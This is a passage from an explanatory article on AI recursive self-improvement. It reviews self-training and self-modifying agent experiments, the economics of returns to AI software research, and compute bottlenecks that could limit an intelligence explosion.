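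Some evidence suggests that the second factor has been rising. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that each additional ECI point had recently been speeding up AI research by a larger factor than before. The inference rests mainly on METR's estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic, which has a wide margin of error. If that estimate is right, the return has been changing while the capability trend has stayed steady. Millidge himself allowed that scaling might carry a model past a threshold that made stronger self-improvement possible.

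### Whether self-improvement matters in deep learning

Some critics answered Millidge that k hardly matters for neural networks, because such networks are badly suited to recursive self-improvement. Early writers had imagined a program that would read its own source code, find the flaws and quickly fix them. A neural network's abilities lie in billions of numbers that nobody can read and edit in that way. To make a better network, a system would probably have to train a new one, which would cost millions of dollars or much more. If returns on computing power also diminish, each new generation costs more than the last for the same improvement.

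This is a good objection to the idea that a network will rewrite itself within hours. But ordinary, readable software trains the network, selects its data and runs it on chips, and an AI that is good at programming could improve all of that software without understanding any of its own parameters. The critics doubted that such improvements could add much more, and scaling laws cannot be used to test that doubt because they compare models trained in nearly the same way.

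The compute needed for training makes each round longer, which slows an explosion without changing k. It also lowers k if the compute needed for the next model grows faster than the current model's ability to offset it, which is the condition on η again. When the AI Futures Project changed its forecasting model in August 2026 so that software improvements took effect only after a new training run, very fast takeoffs became less likely and its forecasts became somewhat slower.

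## Experiments in which models improve themselves (2022–2026)

A self-improvement experiment can test the whole loop, whereas scaling laws cover only the half that leads from computing power to performance. To provide evidence about k, the experiment has to measure the gains from at least two successive rounds and show whether the improved system is better at making the next improvement. A rising score alone doesn't show this. A student who works through a textbook scores higher every week without getting better at writing textbooks, and a compiler that optimizes itself once gains nothing from a second attempt.

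### Training a model on its own answers

The simplest experiments repeat four steps.

1. The model answers a large set of questions and writes out its reasoning.
2. A filter discards the answers that seem to be wrong.
3. Researchers fine-tune the model on the remaining answers, which means training it further so that it becomes more likely to write answers like these.
4. The new model answers the questions again.

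The improvement depends on the filter, because a model trained on all its answers, good and bad, would mostly learn to keep answering as before.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on its own reasoning. They checked its answers against an answer key and kept the reasoning only when it led to the right answer. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led there. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose from 36.6 to 72.5 per cent. Training GPT-J on the answer key without any reasoning brought it to 60.0 per cent, so only about a third of the gain depended on the model's own reasoning.

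The loop ran until performance levelled off. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 3.1 to 10.1 per cent in 36 rounds, and ten further rounds with hints brought it to 10.7. The number of training steps also grew by 20 per cent each round, from 40 in the first to about 7,900 in the thirtieth, where Zelikman and colleagues capped it. Even if every round had brought the same gain, the gain per step would have fallen about 200-fold.

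In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) trained Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, on its own reasoning without using an answer key. The model answered each question 32 times, and the researchers trained it on the reasoning that led to the most common answer. On GSM8K, where they also took the most common answer as the model's final one, accuracy rose from 74.4 per cent before training to 82.1 per cent afterwards.

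They ran only one round, but their results suggest that a second would have produced a smaller gain. Voting beat a single answer by 17.9 percentage points before training and by 8.6 points after, and this margin is roughly what the model could learn from its own votes. The margin shrank on all six of their tests, to between a fifth and nine tenths of its earlier size. The comparison is rough, because they used more varied samples for voting after training than before.

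Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, measured two successive gains. They first trained the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 2 on a few thousand examples based on human-written data. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new request and graded each answer out of five, and the researchers trained it to prefer its highest-graded answer to its lowest. They also tested how often the model agreed with people about which of two answers was better. That test makes the experiment unusually relevant to k, because a better grader produces better training data for the next round.

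| Measure | First gain | Second gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (percentage points) | 5.4 | 5.1 | 0.93 |
| The same win rate converted to Elo points | 87 | 60 | 0.69 |
| MT-Bench, a test of conversation (points out of 10) | 0.23 | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| Agreement with people as a grader (percentage points) | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.76 |

Some of the ratios are above one and others are below it, although they all describe the same three models. Part of the spread comes from the choice of units, and part is probably noise. The win rates are based on 805 requests, so chance could shift each by a percentage point or more. The second round also used 75 per cent more training data than the first, so the gain in win rate per example fell by almost half.

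Some of the improvement may not be real, because the model's answers became 2.3 times as long and GPT-4, which judged the contests, may have favoured them for their length. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3 to 57.7 per cent over the same two rounds. Yuan and colleagues thought the gains would probably level off in realistic settings.

All three experiments changed the model's weights. Their results fit Millidge's 2022 guess, made with 65 per cent confidence, that the gains from repeated self-training generally diminish. But they support it only weakly, because even the best experiment has only two comparable gains.

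### Why self-training levels off

Stronger support comes from Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, who measured how much a model's own filter improves its answers. They defined the generation–verification gap as

gap = accuracy of the answers the filter keeps − accuracy of all the answers.

If training makes the model reproduce the kept answers faithfully, each round's gain equals the gap, and k for this loop is the ratio of each gap to the previous one.

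Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right, and its filter catches 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the remaining 80 answers, 75 per cent are right, which is a gap of 15 points over the original 60 per cent. A model trained on them is right 75 per cent of the time, but the errors it still makes are the ones it could not recognize. Unless training has also improved its judgement, the filter will catch nothing in the next round, and the gap will be zero. k therefore depends on how much each round improves the model's judgement.

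Song and colleagues repeated the process on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged their own answers, and training changed their weights. The gap shrank nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every model size. For this loop, k was clearly below one, as Millidge had expected.

In the first round, the two smaller models improved by more than the gap could explain, because training had taught them to write their answers in the format the test required. With only the final scores, researchers would have counted the extra gain as self-improvement.

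Repeated rounds also made the answers less varied. The 7-billion-parameter model's chance of getting at least one answer right went up when it had only a few attempts at a question, but went down when it had many. This is probably because the model sometimes produced an unusual correct answer, failed to select it and trained on a common wrong one instead. Later rounds would then have fewer good answers to select from.

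Larger models gained more from a single round on some tasks. On small sudoku puzzles, a Qwen-2 model with 72 billion parameters got 8.8 per cent right, and filtering its own answers raised this by 17 points, while the smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing. No model gained much on trivia questions, because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. On GSM8K, larger models did not keep improving for more rounds than smaller ones. All these models are much weaker than the best models of 2026, and the pattern may not hold for those.

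### What outside feedback changes

A program's test suite or a proof checker can catch errors that the model itself would accept, which removes the limit set by the model's judgement. In the example above, a perfect check would remove all 40 wrong answers, and the gap would close only when the model stopped making mistakes. Another approach is to improve the model's judgement. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a method called Meta-Rewarding, in which a model also grades its own grading and trains on the result. But the model is still the only source of information, so it may repeat its grading mistakes when it reviews them.

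Even with a perfect check, the loop can stall because the model produces too few correct solutions. A model that solves a problem once in every 1,000 attempts has only a 12 per cent chance of solving it in 128 attempts, and if every attempt fails, it has nothing to learn from. Zelikman and colleagues found that without hints their loop stopped once the model could not solve any new training questions, even though they had an answer key. Someone also has to supply harder problems once the model has solved the old ones.

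Some checks catch more errors than others. An answer key accepts faulty reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer, and on a test with five options a blind guess is right a fifth of the time. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied reasoning to get more right answers, the resulting models were worse. A proof checker does not have this weakness because it examines every step.

Some results in AI research can be checked quickly and reliably. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) describes a system that writes kernels, the small programs that carry out basic operations on AI chips. A computer can automatically test whether a kernel gives correct results and how fast it runs. A new training method is much harder to check, because the only sure test may be to train a large model with it. Outside feedback is therefore likely to sustain self-improvement for longer in kernel design than in the choice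 of training methods.

### Programs that rewrite their own code

Other experiments keep the model's weights fixed and let the model rewrite the program that chooses its inputs and handles its replies. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), by Zelikman and three other researchers, starts with a short program, called an improver, that asks a language model for better versions of a piece of code and returns the one with the highest score. The researchers then ran the improver on its own code. They scored each new version by how well it improved solutions to a separate problem, finding a hidden pattern in strings of noisy bits.

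With GPT-4 as the language model, the average score on new instances of the problem rose during the first three rounds. With the weaker GPT-3.5 it fell, and only three of 25 runs improved by at least 3 per cent. Scores also fell with Mixtral, an openly available model, though more gradually. The procedure was the same in each case, so whether it raised or lowered scores depended on the strength of the model. The failure of a loop with one model is therefore poor evidence that it will fail with a better one.

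*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* comes close to testing whether improvement makes further improvement easier, because its score measures skill at improving code. An improver that GPT-4 produced in four rounds also beat the original on five new problems. It scored 75.1 per cent on Boolean satisfiability, compared with 21.2 for the original, but only 22.1 on an assignment problem, compared with 20.6. The paper acknowledges that an improver's skill at improving other programs is not the same as its skill at improving itself. The loop also takes a lot of computation, because each improver has to be run repeatedly on the test problem to be scored.

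The experiment also showed that outside feedback can be faulty. One improved program returned its predictions in a form that the scoring code was not written to handle, and received an accuracy score of more than 1,000 per cent. A loop that relied on this score would have selected the error and built on it.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), by Zhang and colleagues, describes a longer run with a better comparison. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change would help. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with tests. They began with a simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose an agent from an archive of earlier versions, and that agent studied its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its code. The new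 version joined the archive if it could still edit code. The language models' weights stayed fixed.

The best agent solved 50 per cent of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a test based on real software repairs, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on a sample of 50 problems, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full test. Such shortfalls are common when researchers pick the best of many candidates on a small sample, because the top score there is probably due partly to luck.

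In one comparison run, the original agent wrote all the modifications instead of the improved agents. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off, and the full system did better on both tests. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that the improved agents were better at making improvements. It doesn't show that k is above one, because a better agent can slow the decline in gains without preventing it.

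A second comparison run, which had no archive and always modified the latest version, also did worse than the full system because one bad change made later ones harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only the current best would have discarded them. Part of the success therefore came from a search procedure that people had designed and the agents could not change.

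Many of the agents' discoveries were familiar techniques, such as viewing part of a file or making several attempts and choosing the best. The final SWE-bench agent was about as good as the best independently verified, human-designed open-source agent. The experiment thus shows self-improving agents catching up with human designers, and the returns may be lower once the familiar ideas run out.

The gain from the changes to the agent's code also depended on the model it used. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0 per cent of 200 SWE-bench problems and the improved one solved 59.5 per cent, a gain of 40.5 percentage points. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the same changes raised the score by 10 points, from 23.0 to 33.0 per cent. Better models may therefore increase the gains from better code, but this loop could not exploit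 that by itself because it could not train a better model.

Newer systems are designed to select for improvement more directly. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. That measure is closer to k than the agent's own score is. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and this has brought gains in several domains. To show that the edited procedure caused those gains, researchers would need a comparison run in which the procedure stayed fixed.

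### From a better component to faster research

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, improves programs that people choose. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a programmer supplies instructions, a first version of the code and an evaluator that scores it. Language models propose changes, and the system stores the best correct programs in a database that it draws on for later attempts. This process improves the programs but does not change the models' weights.

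AlphaEvolve has found new methods for multiplying matrices, an operation that accounts for much of the computation in training neural networks. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved on it for 14. One of its methods multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method, a saving of only 2 per cent.

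Google DeepMind has also used AlphaEvolve on matrix-multiplication kernels, data-centre scheduling and circuit design, according to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025). Faster kernels speed up the training of language models, including any that later run AlphaEvolve, so work on kernels can feed back into AlphaEvolve itself. But by Amdahl's law, a large improvement to one kernel may have little effect on total training time. If a kernel takes up 5 per cent of training time and becomes 25 per cent faster, it then takes 4 per cent of the original training time, so training becomes only 1 per cent shorter.

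The effect on the next round is smaller still. Suppose training time is the only limit on research, and the researchers would have found another 1 per cent saving in the next cycle anyway. Because they now work about 1 per cent faster, they find a saving of about 1.01 per cent in the same time. The first saving has added 0.01 percentage points to the second, so k is about 0.01 over one cycle. The faster kernel stays in use and adds a similar amount in every later cycle, but these additions take about a hundred cycles to match the original gain, or 25 years at four cycles a year.

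A larger k would require improvements to many components at once. If these halved the total time, research would go twice as fast, and researchers would find two further halvings in the next cycle instead of one. The first halving would have led to one extra halving, so k would be one over a single cycle. As with folded-in Moore's law, this assumes that later improvements are no harder to find than earlier ones.

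## Returns to AI software research, estimated from data (2024–2026)

A faster kernel or a better training method speeds up later research, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas. Economists have studied the balance between these two effects in human research for decades. They measure this balance with r, which has a practical advantage over k because researchers can estimate it from past human work before any AI system improves itself unaided.

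### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the standard equation in 1995, in a model of why ever larger numbers of researchers had not made the economy grow faster. For AI, let A be the level of software, measured by how much research work a chip can do in an hour, and let E be the research input, such as the number of researchers. The yearly growth rate of A is

c·A^(−β)·E^λ,

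where c is a constant. β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a doubling of A halves the growth that the same team can achieve. λ describes how well researchers work side by side. Twice as many researchers produce twice the growth if λ is 1, but only 1.4 times the growth if λ is 0.5, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling A then doubles the research work the chips can do, so E is proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above one.

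Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the threshold with AI researchers who write papers. At first, one AI writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. If the next doubling requires 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If they require 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Progress keeps a constant pace only if each doubling requires exactly twice as many papers as the one before. The first case corresponds to an r of about 0.63 and the second to about 1.7.

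Small differences in r matter a lot after several doublings. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes three months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 1.1 months | 19 months |
| 1 | the same | 3 months | 30 months |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 14 months | 74 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. At an r of 1.2, the equation then implies infinitely many further doublings in the following nine months, so r would have to fall at some point. The value of r determines only whether growth speeds up, while λ affects how sharply. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 brings both totals closer to the 30 months of steady growth, at 23 months for an r of 1.2 and 46 months for an r of 0.8.

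### How r differs from k

The level of software has a ceiling if k stays at 0.8, but with an r of 0.8 it rises without limit at a falling growth rate. When λ is 1, this rise eventually follows the fourth power of time.

This is because the AI researchers in the growth equation keep working, whereas each gain in the series for k leads to one further gain and then has no effect. At an r of 0.8, the number of doublings per month shrinks roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum has no limit. An r below one therefore rules out self-sustaining acceleration on fixed chips, but not large improvements.

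Forethought gives an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes 32 times as efficient in about ten months even though progress is slowing.

### Chips and the whole economy

One way to estimate r for AI software is to look at other kinds of research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Density doubled about every two years, or roughly 20 times over the period, while research doubled a little over four times. Chips therefore had an r of about 5, even though the rise in researchers looks like a sign of severely diminishing returns. Forethought cites similar estimates by Davidson, of about 7 for computing hardware over the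 long run and about 5 for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022, and warns that both may be somewhat too high.

Estimates of r for the economy as a whole are very different. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* quotes an r of about 0.32 from the study by Bloom and colleagues, and its own replication gave 0.25. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 3/4 and a β of 2.4, which makes r about 0.31. The lower λ hardly changes the result, because long-run trends determine only the ratio of λ to β. The paper also reports that research effort grew by 4.3 per cent a year from 1930 to 2015. At an r of 0.31, that growth would improve technology by about 1.3 per cent a year.

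The same method gives values on opposite sides of one when applied to chips and to the economy. A forecaster will therefore expect an explosion if they think AI software resembles chips, but not if they think it resembles the economy. Hanson and Kurzweil also chose different reference classes for growth, and their conclusions depended on that choice.

Much of the gap arises because the two studies measure different outputs. Chip density is a count of transistors, while economic productivity measures the value of what people produce, and a chip with twice as many transistors is rarely worth twice as much to its user. Neither study measured how much research a chip can do, which is what a fully automated research loop depends on.

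A low r doesn't rule out rapid progress from other sources either. Even with the economy-wide figures, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* projects that technology would improve about 50-fold in a decade, which would take more than 300 years at the usual pace. The projection relies on very fast growth in the number of effective AI researchers, but not all of that growth has to come from software.

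### Arguments from diminishing returns

François Chollet, who created the Keras machine-learning library, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better tools for making discoveries. Yet he judged that physics advanced about as much from 1900 to 1950 as from 1950 to 2000, although the number of researchers doubled every 15 to 20 years and their computers became vastly faster. He attributed this to the growing difficulty of the remaining problems, the effort of communicating within larger communities and the longer training each new generation needs. He expected self-improving AI to meet similar obstacles and to progress linearly at best.

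However, steady progress from a growing number of researchers is compatible with any value of r, as the example of chips shows. At Chollet's rates, the number of researchers doubled about three times in half a century. His example would imply an r below one if physics doubled fewer than three times in those years, but nobody has a scale for measuring doublings of physics. Scientific progress also did not increase the number of researchers in his example, whereas better software would increase the number of AI researchers if it let the same chips run more of them. Communication and training might take much less effort for AIs, as Yudkowsky argued, but the problems would still get harder, and β already represents that.

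Chollet also argued that no single brain could design an intelligence greater than its own, because human achievements come from a whole civilization. This is a good objection to scenarios with a single machine, but a weaker one to the growth equation, in which E stands for an entire research community. Forethought expects that by the time AI can do all AI research, companies will have enough chips to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

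The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more careful case in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and he doubts that it has any, partly because good ideas become harder to find. His example is the 18-fold rise in chip research. Taken alone, the example does not support his conclusion, because the same figure gives chips an r of 5. Falling output per researcher shows that β is above zero, but acceleration requires only that β is below λ.

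Thorstad argues more persuasively that an r for transistors may greatly overstate the returns in intelligence, because chess programs improved much more slowly than the chips they ran on. The growth equation avoids this problem by measuring software in units of research work, but then it has to treat more AI researchers as equivalent to better ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

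This objection is a reason to distrust the equation, but not clearly a reason to think r is lower. Better software also makes AI systems more capable, and a measure that only counts copies misses that benefit. Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is harder to meet, because the evidence would have to come from software itself rather than from chips or the economy.

### Estimates from software

Epoch AI's researchers published the first systematic estimates in 2024. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers measure how many rating points each change adds, and the researchers converted those points into the extra computing time that would have added as many. They measured research input by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes. The resulting r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance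 that the true value is above one is about one in eight.

Much less data was available for four other fields, where the only measure of output was an average rate of improvement over several years. Research input was the number of people who had published relevant papers.

| Field | What improved | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Computing time needed for a given strength | 0.83 |
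| Linear programming (a planning method) | Speed of solving problems | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Computing power needed for training | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Amount of experience needed for training | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability | Speed of solving problems | 3.5 |

For computer vision, the 5th to 95th percentile range was 0.8 to 2.4. None of the four estimates was significantly above one. Each combines a broad prior assumption about r with a single data point, which is not enough to test whether the growth equation fits the field. Epoch AI gave the chess estimate the most weight.

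The measures for vision and reinforcement learning also don't match the loop in the equation. A method that halves the compute needed to train a model does not by itself let the same chips run twice as many copies of it. The saved compute can instead be used to train a larger and more capable model, but how much that adds to research has to be estimated separately.

In 2025 Eth and Davidson combined these results with evidence on how quickly AI software was improving. The computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level had halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a model of fixed ability had halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, although cheaper hardware and lower profit margins explain some of that fall. They settled on a halving time of roughly 6 months for both.

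Eth and Davidson also estimated r for algorithms in general. Across many kinds of algorithm, the median improvement for large problems was 28 per cent a year, while US programming jobs and computer-science degrees grew by about 7 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4. They advise treating this estimate very cautiously, and rightly, since most programmers never try to invent a better algorithm.

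They made two adjustments to these figures. Improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompts and tools, multiply the gains from better training, which they thought might as much as double r. New abilities that efficiency measures miss might plausibly double it again. Their best guess was an r between 1 and 4.

Eth and Davidson then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, because all the past progress happened while computing power was growing. Both ranges are judgements rather than statistical intervals. The second runs from half the threshold to twice it, so it is centred on the threshold on a logarithmic scale. They still thought an explosion decently likely if AI came to do all AI research. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but it depends heavily on adjustments that nobody has measured.

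### A ratio of two growth rates

Most of these estimates have the same simple calculation behind them. If software grows at a steady rate, the quantity A^(−β)·E^λ must stay constant, so the growth of E has to make up for the growth of A. This happens when β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of E, which gives

r = growth rate of A / growth rate of E.

The growth rates in this formula are logarithmic. If software efficiency triples every year, its rate is ln 3, or about 1.10. If research input doubles every year, its rate is ln 2, or about 0.69, and r is 1.6. If research input quadruples every year, r is 0.8. The way research input is counted can therefore determine whether r is above 1, which implies an intelligence explosion, or below 1, which implies that progress slows down.

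*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small models to 10-fold a year for everything that goes into a large one. The table shows what some of these rates would imply.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | r if input doubles each year | r if input triples | r if input quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
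| 1.5-fold | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

Cunningham and colleagues take both rates to be threefold, which makes r equal to one. Studies of staff numbers at the leading companies suggest growth of two- to threefold a year, and the total supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues leave out the recent surge in research done by AI systems, because nobody outside the companies knows what share of research spending it accounts for. Including it would increase the growth of research input and lower r.

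Estimates of r depend on who counts as a researcher, and there is no settled rule for this. Tadepalli reports that staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, while research and engineering staff across the sector has grown by about 23 per cent a year. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, r is about 1.1 with the company figure and 4.4 with the sector figure. The company figure leaves out academic work that the companies use. For example, language models rely on residual connections, a technique from computer vision that lets information skip layers of a network. The sector figure includes many people who contribute nothing to the most advanced models.

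The formula is also exact only when growth is steady. If staff numbers have jumped and software progress is still speeding up in response, the ratio understates r. This could be happening, because the leading companies have expanded very quickly since the release of ChatGPT, but the data on software progress since 2024 are too sparse to show it.

### Where algorithmic progress came from

The usual figure of about threefold a year comes from the 2024 study *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which compared 231 models and produced the halving time of about 8 months that Eth and Davidson used. Of two studies from late 2025, one gives a higher figure and the other a lower one.

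In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Anson Ho and colleagues placed models and benchmarks on a single capability scale. According to Tadepalli, they attribute 0.30 points of yearly progress on that scale to software and 0.27 to computing power. If the computing power used for training grew about 4.5-fold a year, software contributed the same progress as a fivefold yearly increase in computing power would have. This is well above the 2024 figure and, with staff growing 2.4-fold a year, would put r at about 1.9.

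Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), took the more direct approach of retraining old kinds of network with and without particular inventions, then extrapolating the savings to the largest models. They could explain a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, most of it from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over its predecessor is slight in small training runs but becomes very large as they grow. According to Tadepalli, changes whose benefit grows with scale account for a factor of about 2,700, which leaves a factor of only 2.6 for improvements that work equally well at every size.

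If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of the apparent progress in software was progress in chips. The transformer saved companies more compute as they trained larger models, even in years without new ideas. On a fixed stock of chips, these gains would stop. A 2.6-fold gain over eleven years is only about 9 per cent a year, and would give an r of about 0.1.

That value is almost certainly too low for predicting an explosion. An AI that found an equally good successor to the transformer would get its full benefit at today's scale immediately, without waiting for larger training runs. Only the part of the historical gain that came from scaling up after each discovery would disappear, and no one has published a separate figure for it. Cunningham and colleagues also give a less pessimistic reading of the same study, with progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale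 of the largest models. With the same growth in staff, those rates correspond to an r of about 0.5 and 1.1.

Neither study measures how efficiently a finished model runs, which matters most for a fixed stock of chips. *The Price of Progress*, another 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues, estimates this from the prices of openly available models. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell 3.2-fold per year, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.5 to 6.8. The estimate covers few models and only about a year and a half. Some of the saving may also have come from using more computing power in training to make models cheaper to run, which a fixed stock of chips would limit.

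### The estimates of 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concludes that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, but stresses that the data are limited. Its 22 signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Eth and Davidson. The paper relies on 2025 estimates by Ho and Parker Whitfill of the returns to software research in three fields of AI, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The highest was for language models, at 1.89 with a range of 1.07 to 3.21.

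Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half if r stayed within those values and nothing else held research back. The timing is sensitive to r even within their range. With a λ of 1 and a first doubling of three months, the growth equation gives a tenfold increase after about 25 months if r is 1.2 and after about 10 months if r is 1.9.

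Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models is much higher than the value of one that Cunningham and colleagues use, probably mainly because Ho and Whitfill counted published papers as research input. Papers leave out most of what AI companies spend on research, and that spending has grown very quickly. When Tadepalli includes the computing power used for experiments, the growth in research input rises from 2.4-fold to about 3.2-fold a year. This alone would lower Tadepalli's estimate of r from 1.07 to 0.8, without considering whether a shortage of experiments would hold AI researchers back.

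The newest estimate of r, published by Tadepalli in October 2026, is 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli combined four measures of efficiency growth, giving half the weight to the falling cost of running models and a sixth each to the 2024 study of language models, a study of computer vision and the scale-independent gains found by Gundlach and colleagues. The weighted average is 2.5-fold a year, only slightly faster than the growth in staff.

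The central value depends on weights that Tadepalli chose by judgement. r would be about 0.92 if all four measures counted equally, and about 1.36 if the cost of running models were the only measure. The data also cover different periods, since the staff figures begin in late 2022 and the running-cost figures in April 2024.

Tadepalli drew values at random from the ranges for each input, and r exceeded one in 56 per cent of the draws. Tadepalli warns against treating the results as probabilities, because the ranges only reflect the spread of published evidence. In the model, an explosion also requires AI to take over new research tasks quickly enough, but the largest source of uncertainty is the rate at which software becomes more efficient. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for all the other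 inputs together. AI companies could supply much of the missing evidence by publishing how much computing power they have used to train and run their models since 2024.

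## Limits on computing power, and how far an explosion would run (2025–2026)

Tadepalli's model includes the chips that run AI researchers but leaves out the chips those researchers would need to test their ideas. As Cunningham and colleagues note, AI companies often devote a large part of their computing power to experiments. With a fixed stock of chips, a million AI researchers could soon have far more ideas than they could test. Extra researchers would then add little, and progress could slow even if r seemed high enough for an explosion.

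### How much extra labour can add

The size of this bottleneck depends on how well thought can replace experiments. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here K is computing power for experiments, L is human or AI research labour, and Y is the research effort they produce together. If each is measured relative to its present level, all three start at 1. When ρ is 1, compute and labour are interchangeable. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes √(KL). The further ρ falls below zero, the more the scarcer input determines Y.

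If K stays at 1 while L grows, and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, so Y approaches (½)^(1/ρ), or 2^(−1/ρ). No amount of labour can raise research effort above that ceiling. People in this debate often cite a range of −1.22 to −0.15 for ρ, and the table shows how much it matters where in that range the true value lies.

| Increase in research labour | Research effort, ρ = −1.22 | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −0.15 | ρ = 0 |
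|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 1,000-fold | 1.8 | 3.8 | 13 | 32 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 1.8 | 4.0 | 46 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 1.8 | 4 | about 100 | no limit |

Even with a high ceiling, an explosion requires accelerating progress, which happens only if each further increase in labour adds enough to research effort. At a ρ of 0, a 1 per cent increase in labour always adds 0.5 per cent to research effort, so r would have to exceed 2 instead of 1. At a ρ of −0.15, that contribution falls from 0.5 per cent to 0.26 per cent after a 1,000-fold increase in labour. Research would then be 13 times as fast as today, but it would be slowing down if r were below 3.8.

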